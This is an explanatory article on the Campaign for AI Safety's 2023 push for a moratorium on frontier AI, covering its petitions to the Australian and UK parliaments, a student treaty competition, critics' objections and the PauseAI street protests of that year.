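# The Campaign for AI Safety's 2023 petitions and protests for a moratorium on frontier AI

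## The campaign and what it asked for

The Campaign for AI Safety is a small Australian advocacy group founded in 2023 by Nik Samoylov, who runs a market research company. It sought a moratorium, an official halt to the development of AI models more capable than the best ones of that year. The usual reference point was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Companies produce such "frontier" models through training runs, long computations on thousands of specialised chips in which a model learns from data. The campaign chiefly wanted governments to forbid these runs. Samoylov and his supporters feared that AI systems would eventually become too capable for anyone to control and that human extinction could follow, a danger that people in the field call an existential risk.

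The group made its case through petitions to parliaments, advertisements, opinion polls, submissions to official inquiries and a competition for students. It also promoted street protests, but a separate movement, PauseAI, ran most of them.

### Beginnings and means

Samoylov was new to the subject. In his founding post, *Campaign for AI Safety*, published on the web forum LessWrong in the spring of 2023, he wrote that so far it was "just me and my wife" and asked for help from people in advertising, law, politics and accounting. He told commenters that only a couple of weeks earlier he had thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task) was nonsense. He now broadly agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs in a *Time* article in late March. Several commenters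 urged Samoylov to consult people who already worked on AI governance, warning that a clumsy mass campaign could do real damage, and one found it very odd that the campaign's website named nobody. Samoylov promised to consult but kept the campaign's aim.

The figures for the campaign's size come from the campaign itself. In spring 2023 its account held $2,073.24, which Samoylov said was less than the cost of a week of campaigning. A Slack workspace called "AGI Moratorium HQ" had over 160 members, though joining required little commitment. On 30 June, the end of the Australian financial year, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) had AUD 37.33 in the bank. By then it had run a test radio advertisement in Cairns, Queensland, and billboards in San Francisco. It had also promised students AUD 5,500 in prizes, so if the winners were paid, the money came from later donations, membership fees or someone's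 personal funds. Volunteers did much of the writing. Samoylov thanked two of them, Miles Tidmarsh and Sue Anne Wong, for the campaign's reply to an information request from the UK competition regulator.

### The letters of 2023 and PauseAI

The idea of a halt was already in the news when Samoylov started. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement did not call for a halt, which is presumably why the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were able to sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on "A Statement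 on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) backed the statement and pointed to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as models.

According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in the same month, May 2023, after putting his job on hold, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) gives the same account and traces the group's name to the Future of Life Institute's letter.

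### Three versions of a halt

The three organisations made very different demands, although all of them wanted the training of the most powerful models to stop and their slogans sound interchangeable.

The Future of Life Institute made the mildest request. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), it asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies did not act quickly. Companies and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. In *Policymaking In The Pause*, which followed in April, it recommended ordinary regulatory tools such as outside audits, control over access to computing power, and national AI agencies.

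Hardly anyone seems to have wanted just a six-month pause. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and noted that the organisers could not find one participant to defend that position, although many of them had signed the letter. He thought people had signed a compromise to show support for whatever they actually favoured.

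PauseAI asked for more, and its wording changed over time. For its first protest, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the risks and to pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared". By July, its protesters in London were asking for a global pause on "the largest AI training runs". The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) used GPT-4 as the benchmark. Under that version, a model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns), if its training takes over 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), or if its developers can expect it to surpass GPT-4's abilities. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) had replaced GPT-4 in the headline with "the most powerful general AI systems". PauseAI later called the pause an instrument and not the end goal, and argued that a movement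 needs one clear demand to rally behind, which would explain some of the loose wording.

The campaign called for a moratorium on "large-scale AI capabilities R&D", which covers research as well as training. *Advancing AI Safety* (2023), an article the campaign paid the legal news site Above the Law to carry, called for advances in AI capabilities to be "indefinitely stopped" through surveillance of certain chips, cuts in their manufacture and bans on research into general AI. The campaign was more careful when writing to officials. Its July submission on copyright to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), described the group as advocating "a stop on the advancement of AI capabilities". In October, it told the same inquiry that it wanted a stop only for "certain AI capabilities".

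That October text, the Campaign for AI Safety's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW* (2023), comes closest to a workable bill. It proposed that the state prohibit the development of general-purpose AI more powerful than GPT-4. The state would also monitor data centres' power consumption, require cloud providers to identify their customers and report heavy computing, and punish offenders with criminal penalties and fines set as a share of worldwide turnover. The campaign admitted that the effect in New South Wales would be minimal because hardly anyone trained large models there.

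A separate clause on which models government agencies may use is less well thought out. The campaign proposed to bar models above the level of "GPT-3 or GPT-4", but set the limit at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training GPT-4 took far more, so the limit would have barred agencies from using it even though the clause's wording allowed it.

| Text | What would stop | Who would stop it | What would end the halt |
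|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies; governments if the companies delay | The passing of at least six months |
| Campaign for AI Safety, treaty competition, April 2023 | Large chip clusters; training of models above 500 million parameters; all development of AGI | States, under a treaty and criminal law | Universal agreement that it is safe and ethical to resume |
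| PauseAI, May 2023 | "AI development" | Governments, the EU first | Being "sufficiently prepared" |
| Campaign for AI Safety, October 2023 | Development beyond GPT-4 within New South Wales | The state government | No condition given |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All UN member states, through a treaty and an international agency | Knowing how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control |

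The last column matters most. The institute's pause had a minimum length and could expire. Under the other proposals, the ban would stay until somebody showed that lifting it was safe. PauseAI accepted that this might never happen, because making such systems safe may be impossible. In his report on the UN Security Council's first meeting about AI, in July 2023, Samoylov asked for a "proper moratorium" on AGI development and dismissed "responsible AGI" as a substitute.

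### From demand to treaty

The campaign set out the strictest version of its demand in the brief for a competition announced on 28 April 2023. It offered prizes of AUD 4,000, 1,000 and 500 to students of law, philosophy and related subjects for drafting an international treaty of no more than ten pages. In the *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023), the campaign told entrants to work from Yudkowsky's article and said it expected the provisions in the table, an international body to oversee the treaty, effective means of enforcement, and a ban on quantum computers, which the article doesn't mention, in anything to do with AI.

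Under the proposed treaty, a university in a signatory country could not train a language model with one billion parameters for any purpose, because the model would be twice the size limit. Training several smaller models to work together would not get around the limit, which also covers combinations of models. There would be no large clusters left to rent. Any researcher who meant the model as a step towards AGI would be committing a crime under national law. The treaty would have no expiry date, and a single government could keep it in force by refusing to agree to end it.

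A limit of 500 million parameters was very low even then. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. PauseAI's later threshold is two thousand times the campaign's. The campaign also left the hardest drafting to the students, who had to decide what counts as a "large" cluster or as AGI, and what to do about a country that refuses to sign. The campaign would judge their drafts on clarity, legality, effectiveness and comprehensiveness.

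The campaign promoted the competition through the paid article, student newspapers' newsletters and an Instagram campaign. Samoylov counted 43 entries, a few more than the organisers had expected, and the judging took longer than planned. Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee won first prize for a joint draft, with Ketan Aggarwal second and Kanishk Kumar Singh third. Entrants gave up copyright in their drafts, so any government could have used them for free.

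### The case for a halt

In the founding *Campaign for AI Safety* post and its comments, Samoylov argued that progress in AI capabilities had to stop until the alignment problem was solved. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and he firmly believed that nobody would work it out soon. He did not see a halt happening "without the force of law". He reasoned that passing a law would take political action, which would require a public that knew about the danger, so he aimed the campaign at voters.

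In its October submission, the Campaign for AI Safety added an argument that does not depend on what goals AI systems might have. It argued that once an overly powerful model exists, people can copy it and misuse becomes hard to prevent, so it is sensible to intervene before anyone trains it. Its evidence included a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, instructions for making them, and the names of suppliers unlikely to check orders. The campaign took this to mean that non-experts could acquire and release a virus. The students did neither, and making a virus from a chatbot's instructions takes laboratory skill that the exercise did not test.

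The Campaign for AI Safety also supported indirect ways of slowing the industry. In its July submission, it argued that companies should need each author's specific consent before training on copyrighted work, partly because getting consent would take time and slow the race between them. PauseAI lists a ban on training with copyrighted material for the same purpose.

### The objections of 2023

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest case against the idea in *AI pause will likely backfire*, her contribution to West's debate. She disputed Samoylov's premise, arguing that alignment research was going well because researchers at last had capable models to experiment on. A pause, she argued, would confine them to GPT-4 or weaker models and send the field back to armchair theory. Much of the disagreement is about this forecast. David Manheim, who took the other side in the debate, concluded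 afterwards that most of the differences were about predictions and few about values.

Belrose's main point about enforcement was that chips keep improving. If performance for a given price kept doubling every two and a half years, as it had historically, the same money would buy sixteen times as much computation after ten years of pause and 256 times as much after twenty, so evading the ban would get easier every year. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, companies could jump straight to much stronger models, without intermediate ones in which to find faults. Belrose observed that neither PauseAI nor the Future of Life Institute proposed to stop hardware research.

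The campaign wanted to shut clusters and cut chip production, so this objection applies less to it, and a ban that is never lifted produces no sudden jump. But these measures would be a much bigger intervention, because the same chips run video games and scientific computing. Supporters replied that the chip supply chain has few links and that large training runs use enough electricity to be noticeable. PauseAI conceded that training might one day be possible on consumer hardware, and proposed that in that case the publication of new algorithms and the improvement of chips be restricted. Alexander thought that even drastic limits on computing would delay the most advanced AI by about thirty years at best.

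Belrose expected every country to see an advantage in staying out of a moratorium treaty, or in signing it and cheating. She quoted Yudkowsky's remark that one should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" as a sign of where enforcement would lead. The campaign's brief for students does not call for such strikes. Belrose was even more worried that a world authority strong enough to make every country comply might become a permanent tyranny. Manheim answered that arms-control treaties had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without such an authority, and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had held.

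PauseAI's *FAQ* replies that China would be a party to the treaty, that it already regulated AI more strictly than almost anyone, and that it alone had raised the possibility of a pause at the Security Council. *The Feasibility of a Pause* goes further, arguing that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would halt the most advanced work because the leading companies are there. That is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's own proposal, which calls for a global treaty because no country can be expected to hold back for long while others carry on.

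Alexander worried more about lost benefits than about tyranny. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought a century without advanced AI carried a more than 50% risk of catastrophe or steep decline from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. On those numbers, a short, well-timed pause is attractive but a permanent one is a disaster. The Campaign for AI Safety replied that AI in 2023 was already at "an optimal level", that existing systems would bring years of further benefits, and that it did not object to specialised tools such as software that finds cracks in bridges. This is a fair defence of a ban on going beyond GPT-4, but it does not fit the treaty brief, which would have prevented anyone from training another GPT-2.

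## The petitions to the Australian and UK parliaments

The campaign held that only law could bring about a halt, and in 2023 its supporters requested one from the Australian and UK parliaments through official e-petitions. In this process, someone submits a text on the parliament's own website, officials or members check it against a set of rules, and the public signs it there. Petitions on outside sites such as Change.org don't count in either country, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Frequently asked questions* and the UK Parliament's *How petitions work*.

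Samoylov petitioned the Australian House of Representatives. Greg Colbourn petitioned the UK Parliament, and the campaign promoted his petition in its newsletters. Both petitions drew very few signatures, but only the Australian one went to a government minister.

### Samoylov's petition in Canberra

Any Australian citizen or resident who is not a member of parliament can petition the House. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Infosheet 11*, the text must ask for something within federal power and use moderate language, and its reasons and request together must not exceed 250 words. A group of members, the Petitions Committee, checks these points before anyone can sign. It does not check whether the petition's claims are true, and it takes no view on the request. Once the committee approves an e-petition, people have four weeks to sign it, with one signature per email address.

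Samoylov's petition was waiting for this check when the Campaign for AI Safety posted its first newsletter. The committee then accepted it as EN5163. Signing closed on 12 July, so the petition must have opened in mid-June. In late June, about halfway through the signing period, Samoylov (2023) reported that it was "gaining momentum" with 53 signatures. This is the last known count; the final one may have been higher. The newsletters linked to the petition but did not quote it, so its exact wording is unclear, though Samoylov presumably asked for some form of moratorium.

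Petition EN5163 reached the House on Monday 31 July, and the committee referred it to Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science. The Campaign for AI Safety told its supporters that ministers have 90 days to respond, which gave Husic until 29 October. Under the House's standing orders, however, the committee "may refer" a petition and the minister "shall be expected to respond". The House's guidance for petitioners says that replies sometimes take longer.

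It is unclear whether Husic ever replied. The committee's chair announces ministers' replies in the House, and Hansard, the official record of proceedings, prints them. On 7 August, Hansard (2023) listed 81 replies. The 4 September and 13 November editions list another 16 and 67. None of these 164 replies is from Husic or responds to EN5163.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that Husic did not reply. The first list came only a week after the petition reached the House, and the second covers replies the committee had received by 9 August. The November list stops at 18 October, eleven days before Husic's time to reply ran out, so a reply sent on the last permitted day would have appeared in a later report. Ministers also replied well after the target date in other cases. The August list, for example, includes an answer to a petition about capping politicians' income in line with the government's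 COVID disaster payments.

Other petitions, including small ones, got quick answers. On 7 August the committee presented a paper petition from 55 people against the indefinite detention of refugees, and by 18 October it had received the Home Affairs minister's reply. The November list also includes replies to six petitions with petition numbers within eight of EN5163. So Husic was slower than several of his colleagues, but the three lists don't show anything more.

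The House probably had no minimum number of signatures for referral when Samoylov's petition, EN5163, went to Husic. About a month later, on 4 September 2023, the committee's chair, Susan Templeman, told the House that a public survey on whether to set a minimum had run through August and just closed. More than 15,000 people had taken part, and the committee had yet to consider the results. The committee now normally sends a petition to a minister only if at least 50 people have signed it, and EN5163 would have qualified by three signatures on the last known count. Its referral therefore shows that it met the House's rules on form, but is little evidence of public support.

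Some petitioners collect many signatures in only four weeks. The committee's November report also presented an e-petition with 11,291 signatures for a moratorium on offshore wind turbines near the Illawarra coast in New South Wales.

### The British petitions

In the UK, a petitioner first needs five supporters. Staff then check the text against a long list of grounds for rejection. A petition must call for a specific action by the government or the House of Commons, on a matter that one of them is directly responsible for. It may not contain "false or unproven statements". If it passes, British citizens and UK residents can sign it for six months.

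The first British petition discussed here was *Invite impartial experts to brief parliament on existential risk from AI* (petition 638763). It welcomed Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's recent recognition of existential risk and asked him to meet experts with no financial ties to AI companies and invite them to brief Parliament on the danger of AGI. It names no author. According to Repetition.me (2023), an independent site that copies official UK petitions, someone submitted it on 27 May 2023 and the UK Parliament's petitions team rejected it on 2 June. The team explained that individual parliamentarians decide who briefs them, so neither the government nor Parliament as a body is responsible. It suggested that the petitioner sign an existing petition for the statutory regulation of AI.

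The petition was rejected because it asked for a meeting, which was the wrong kind of request, and not because of any judgment about whether AI is dangerous. A meeting was a much more modest request than a worldwide ban.

Colbourn submitted petition 639956 eighteen days later, on 20 June, and the petitions team published it on 28 June. *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology* (Colbourn, 2023) began with almost the same sentence about the prime minister but asked the government to seek a global moratorium "until AI Safety/Alignment research catches up". The petitions team accepted this request because diplomacy is the government's job.

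Both petitions use mostly the same supporting text, but Colbourn softened a few claims. The rejected version stated that AGI "is on the horizon" and that powerful AI systems "are already uncontrollable". Colbourn attributed the first claim to "many" and the second to "some experts". The rule on unproven statements may explain the change, though the petitions team had not cited it. His text is unclear about what would stop, because the request covers "the technology", which could mean all AI, while the explanation refers to systems much more intelligent than humans.

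The campaign's newsletters reported 38 signatures on the UK petition in early August, 40 in the next update and 48 in September (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). In late October the campaign gave 48 again in an identically worded paragraph, so it may not have checked the count. The petition's UK Parliament page showed 145 signatures when it closed on 28 December.

Two thirds of the signatures therefore came after the September newsletter. In that period the UK government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, PauseAI organised protests, and the campaign put up a few billboards in London. Any of these might have brought in signers, but the totals alone cannot show which did. The petition averaged fewer than one signature a day, far below the roughly 55 a day it needed to reach the 10,000 that bring a government response.

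### Fifty signatures and ten thousand

The petitions had different outcomes almost entirely because the two parliaments have different rules. Colbourn's petition fell short even though it had nearly three times as many signatures as the last known count for Samoylov's.

| | Australian House of Representatives | UK Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to start | One citizen or resident | One citizen or resident and five supporters |
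| Signing period for e-petitions | Four weeks | Six months |
| Signatures for a written government reply | Apparently no minimum in July 2023; later 50 | 10,000 |
| Who decides whether the government must answer | The Petitions Committee, case by case | The signature count |
| Signatures for a possible debate | No threshold | 100,000 |

The British minimum is 200 times as high as even the later Australian one. Britain has only about two and a half times as many people, so population explains very little of the gap.

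The two parliaments designed their petition systems to solve different problems. Before 2008, Australia's House of Representatives forwarded petitions to ministers, who seldom answered. The House then set up the Petitions Committee to ensure that every petition presented was properly considered, and it became normal to refer petitions to ministers with a request for a written answer. The House introduced online petitions in 2016, which greatly increased the number of petitions and seems to have prompted the committee to ask about a minimum number of signatures. The current parliament's committee is reviewing the rules again. According to the Department of the House of Representatives' *Inquiry into the standing orders relating to petitions*, its questions include how AI and automated systems affect the authenticity of petitions.

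The British thresholds predate the current website. According to the UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*, the government opened a petitions site in 2011 and promised debates for petitions with 100,000 signatures. It added the lower threshold a year later. In the ministerial statement announcing it, which Parallel Parliament (2012) reproduces, the government promised that each response would set out its policy on the issue and any relevant business in Parliament. Departments would publish the response online and email it to signers who had asked for updates.

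No number of signatures obliges the Australian or UK government to do what petitioners want. Even with 10,000 signatures, Colbourn would have received only a statement of policy, which is also all that a reply from Husic offers.

The Australian system is clearly better for a small group, because a few dozen people can ask a minister to state a position in public. The British system offers more to a large movement, because petitions with 100,000 signatures almost always get a debate, whereas in Australia no number of signatures leads to one. The Australian committee can hold an inquiry into a petition, or a member can move to send it to another committee, but both have been rare.

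The UK's Petitions Committee could also have taken up Colbourn's petition. This group of up to 11 backbench MPs reviews every published petition and can choose to act on one however few signatures it has. It can invite the petitioner to give evidence, press the government for action or put the petition forward for debate. Nothing on the petition's page suggests that the committee did any of this.

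### Later petitions

PauseAI's Australian branch petitioned the House again in September 2025 with e-petition EN7777. According to PauseAI, the petition asked the House to legislate that every future frontier AI system must pass rigorous independent safety evaluations, and to advocate an international treaty to pause frontier development until global safety mechanisms are in place. The treaty request is close to what the campaign wanted in 2023. The evaluations are a more ordinary kind of regulation, and Australia could require them without waiting for other countries.

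The petition collected 168 signatures, at most about three times as many as EN5163 and only slightly more than Colbourn collected. This is a poor result, since PauseAI had grown into an international movement by then. It was still enough for the committee, and this time a reply is on record. PauseAI (2026) reports in its entry for December 2025 that the industry minister declined to commit to mandatory evaluations or to advocate a pause treaty, and pointed to voluntary measures instead.

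This account comes from the petitioners, who had no obvious reason to invent a refusal. The refusal is the only government answer to any of these petitions whose content is known. The petitioners got neither of the things they asked for, but they did get the minister to take a position on a pause treaty, which Colbourn's petition in London did not lead to.

British petitions also kept failing the first check. The UK Parliament petition *Call for international halt to Artificial General Intelligence research* opened with the words "we must consider halting AGI development". Repetition.me (2025) records that the petitions team took six weeks, from 14 October to 25 November 2025, to reject it for not requesting a clear action. The team rejected another petition, *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence*, for a similar reason. Its opening request was for an international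 coalition against such research, but it did not say who should start the coalition, whereas Colbourn had named the government and said what it should seek. The rejection still seems harsh, since the text also said that Parliament should debate forming a coalition.

*Seek a global ban on superintelligence* (Woolley, 2026), Simon Guy Woolley's petition 760674, used the same formula. It called on the government to seek a global agreement banning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to encourage an internationally accepted safe path for developing advanced AI. This is narrower than Colbourn's request because work on advanced AI could continue. Woolley submitted the petition on 10 February 2026, and it opened for signatures on 20 March.

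In early June, eleven weeks later, Woolley's petition had 63 signatures, compared with between 40 and 48 for Colbourn's at the same stage. Signing closed on 20 September, and the final count is unclear. Woolley's petition is very unlikely to have received a government response, which would have required almost 10,000 more signatures in the last fifteen weeks.

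## The street protests of 2023

The protests began in May 2023, about a month before Samoylov's petition opened for signing, and called for much the same halt. PauseAI lists 14 of them between 19 May and 1 November, and marks two, at University College London (UCL) and at Meta, as "not officially PauseAI". The Campaign for AI Safety does not appear to have organised any, but it advertised six in its newsletters and reported four others afterwards.

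Most of the protests were probably tiny, though only four have a head count. Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, found two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, counted five at Microsoft, and Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, about six at UCL. Each reporter saw the protest at only one moment, so other people may have come and gone. The highest figure, 30 to 40, is a participant's estimate for San Francisco on 21 October, posted on LessWrong under the announcement *TOMORROW*. The campaign mentioned only "several activists" for Melbourne, and the other nine protests have no figure.

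Even the San Francisco protest drew fewer people than signed Samoylov's petition. The Campaign for AI Safety reported in July that the petition had closed with 69 signatures, up from 53 in late June.

| Date | Place and target | Organiser | Main demand | Turnout | Campaign's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May | London, Google DeepMind | Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller, for PauseAI | Global moratorium on systems beyond GPT-4 | 2 (reporter) | None known |
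| 20 May | San Francisco, OpenAI | PauseAI | Unclear | No count | None known |
| 23 May | Brussels, Microsoft | PauseAI | A summit and a pause | 5 (reporter) | Reported |
| 24 May | London, Sam Altman's talk at UCL | Stewart and others | A pause beyond GPT-4 | About 6 (reporter) | Reported |
| 3 June | New York, UN headquarters | PauseAI | A summit to halt development | No count | None known |
| 8 June | London, Parliament Square | PauseAI | Unclear | No count | None known |
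| 16 June | Melbourne, Altman's talk | Michael Huang, for PauseAI | Australian leadership on a pause | "Several" (campaign) | Advertised, reported, perhaps helped co-ordinate |
| 29 June | London, Office for AI | PauseAI | A pause within the UK | No count | Advertised, reported |
| 13 July | London, Foreign Office | PauseAI | A global pause on the largest training runs | No count | Reported |
| 18 July | London, Foreign Office | PauseAI | The same | No count | Reported |
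| 11 August | The Hague, Dutch government | PauseAI | Priority for reducing AI risks | No count | Advertised, reported |
| 29 September | San Francisco, Meta | Holly Elmore | An end to open weights | No count | Advertised, reported |
| 21 October | Seven cities, governments and summit guests | PauseAI and local organisers | A ban on building superintelligence | 30–40 in San Francisco (participant) | Advertised, reported |
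| 1 November | Bletchley Park, the AI Safety Summit | PauseAI | The same ban, at once | No count | Advertised |

### Six days in May

The first protesters set up outside Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in King's Cross, London. Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, and Miller, a 23-year-old AI research engineer, brought a banner and a table with academic papers and chocolate brownies. They had planned to protest outside DeepMind for two days and, on the weekend in between, outside a conference of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. They hoped that up to 30 people would come on the first day and that the protest might become weekly, but Foot met only the two of them.

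PauseAI describes the Brussels protest of 23 May as its first public action, but its own list shows protests in London and San Francisco a few days earlier. Brussels may have been the first protest that PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, led himself. Valentine Jones, in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, credits Stewart and Miller with launching the first British protest, at DeepMind. The San Francisco protest took place outside OpenAI's office, but almost nothing else is recorded about it except its date.

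The protesters timed their Brussels visit to coincide with a Microsoft event on AI. PauseAI chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was, in PauseAI's view, well placed to support a pause. One of the five protesters worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation, and another was a robotics student. Meindertsma had also arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, but the meeting did not go ahead as planned. PauseAI's Discord chat group then had about 140 members. Three weeks later, Khatsenkova (2023) put its membership at nearly 300 in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*. Because PauseAI's supporters lived in several countries, few could have attended a protest in Brussels at lunchtime on a Tuesday.

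The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at UCL during a world tour. Kahn saw half a dozen young men outside with signs telling OpenAI to give up on AGI, next to the queue for the 985-seat hall. Vincent (2023), in *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, also saw "a handful of protesters". They wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved the alignment problem. Between chants, they talked with people from the queue.

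Stewart also helped organise this protest, but told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI. He had stood behind a PauseAI banner only days before. In July, PauseAI (2023) listed "Alistair Steward", almost certainly the same man, as the contact for one of its London protests. The campaign credited the UCL protest to PauseAI despite Stewart's denial. So few people were involved that it probably mattered little to anyone there whose protest it was.

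### A summer of government targets

Early on, PauseAI called for governments to hold a summit. PauseAI (2023) repeated this demand when announcing a candlelit vigil outside the UN's New York headquarters at sunset on 3 June. On 7 June, the UK government said it would host an AI safety summit in the autumn. PauseAI protested in Parliament Square on 8 June, but only the date and place of this protest are known.

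With a summit approaching, PauseAI turned to what governments should do beforehand and what they should decide there. On 29 June, its volunteers went to the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, to ask Prime Minister Rishi Sunak for a pause within the UK. PauseAI complained that Sunak had set up a £100 million AI safety taskforce and then said it should also "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". Its protesters argued that a British pause would make a global one far more likely.

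This was in tension with PauseAI's other statements. In its Brussels press release, PauseAI had said that a national pause was difficult because every country has reasons not to go first, and that a summit was therefore necessary. Two weeks after the protest at the Office for AI, it again called for global measures, arguing that nations compete just as companies do. The two positions are compatible if one country's example would lead the others to follow, but PauseAI gave little reason to expect that.

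PauseAI timed its July protests to the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, which Foreign Secretary James Cleverly was to chair on 18 July. It protested for an hour outside the Foreign Office on 13 July and returned during the meeting. Its press releases for the two protests were nearly identical and asked the council for a global pause on the largest training runs.

The Dutch protest seems to have taken place a month late. The Campaign for AI Safety had announced one for 12 July, but PauseAI lists only a protest in The Hague on 11 August. According to the campaign, activists there gave speeches, handed out flyers, talked to residents and called on the Dutch government to prioritize reducing the risks of AI. That demand, at least as the campaign paraphrased it, was much milder than a pause.

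### Melbourne and the campaign's part

The Melbourne protest is the only one that the campaign may have done more than publicise. Altman was speaking at the city's convention centre on 16 June, and PauseAI (2023) scheduled the protest in two parts, from 1:30 to 3 pm and again from 4:30 pm, to meet the audience as it arrived and as it left. The protesters wanted the Australian government to take the lead on a pause and to push for one at the British summit.

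PauseAI directed volunteers to discuss the plans in the Australian channel of its Discord server or in a similar channel on "AGI Moratorium's Slack". The Slack is presumably AGI Moratorium HQ, the workspace that Samoylov had announced to his subscribers that spring in *An Update On The Campaign For AI Safety Dot Org*. Samoylov did not say that the campaign ran the workspace, and described its members only as "like-minded people doing different things".

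Afterwards the campaign named Michael Huang as the organiser and referred readers to PauseAI's press release for "our demands for government intervention". The word "our" suggests that Samoylov saw the protest as part of a shared effort, and he was collecting signatures for his petition in Australia in the same weeks. But Huang organised the protest under PauseAI's name. The campaign contributed publicity and perhaps an online meeting place, and it is unclear whether Samoylov attended.

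Elsewhere, PauseAI or an independent organiser picked the target, wrote the demands and found the people, and the campaign passed the details on to its subscribers. This help sometimes came late. The campaign's newsletter advertising the 29 June protest went up on the Effective Altruism Forum that morning. Some observers still treated the campaign and PauseAI as partners. *Go Mobilize* (2023), a study of what AI protesters could learn from the European protests against genetically modified crops, names the two together when it introduces the first protests against catastrophic AI risk.

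### Meta and open weights

Holly Elmore protested at Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September because she wanted the company to stop publishing its models' weights, or learned parameters. She did not ask it to stop training models. Companies such as OpenAI keep their weights on their own servers, where they can filter what users ask and what the model answers. Meta had let anyone download the weights of Llama 2, its latest language model, and planned to do the same with later models. In a press notice published in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore argued that a company cannot recall published weights if a model turns out to be dangerous, and that anyone who has them can remove the safety training. She called this "irreversible proliferation" and wanted regulators to treat AI like medicines or aircraft, which have to be safe before release.

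*Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023) announced the protest ten days ahead and prompted a long argument about its wording. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Elmore's claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". He thought the models of 2023 were far less dangerous than those that worried people in AI safety, and that false alarms would discredit later warnings. He advised protesting against the release policy because of what future models might do. Tyler Johnston, who had worked on animal advocacy campaigns, replied that most of the public would never notice the distinction, and that precision matters more when drafting laws. Elmore kept the claim, saying the current models were unsafe too.

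Two days before the protest, Elmore did remove an accusation in her first version that Meta was wrongly calling its models open source. Ngo had pointed out that this criticised Meta for not being open enough at a protest against its openness. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, had added that if Meta responded by opening its models further, the protesters would have to come back and complain that things were worse.

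She had also missed that Meta published a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training, until a commenter on LessWrong told her. The press notice mentions this version, which strengthens her case because nobody would need to remove safeguards from it.

The narrower demand attracted some people who did not want a pause. Matthew Barnett was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now", but said he would attend because he expected terrorists to eventually use openly released models. Others thought Meta was the wrong target because its models lagged behind those of companies racing harder to build AGI.

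Elmore scheduled the protest for 4 pm so that the protesters could talk to employees leaving work. Byrnes warned that one of his former employers had told staff to use a side door during a protest. IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* confirms that protesters gathered at Meta, but it is unclear whether employees stopped to talk to them.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of her post, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, Elmore called the event "kind of an experiment" in building a broader coalition. She had already found it harder than she expected to explain why publishing weights is dangerous, even to people who knew the subject. She planned to return to calling for a pause at her next several events, noting that people can support a pause for many different reasons and that it takes much less explaining.

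### Seven cities on 21 October

PauseAI's next protest was its most ambitious of the year, held in several countries on one Saturday, eleven days before the Bletchley summit. The list of places kept changing. In September the campaign was advertising San Francisco, London, The Hague, Jerusalem, Brussels and unnamed places in Italy and Germany. On 12 October, *The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023) still announced protests in seven countries. (Joepio is Meindertsma's username.) PauseAI's press release (2023) announced eight, including Israel and Germany.

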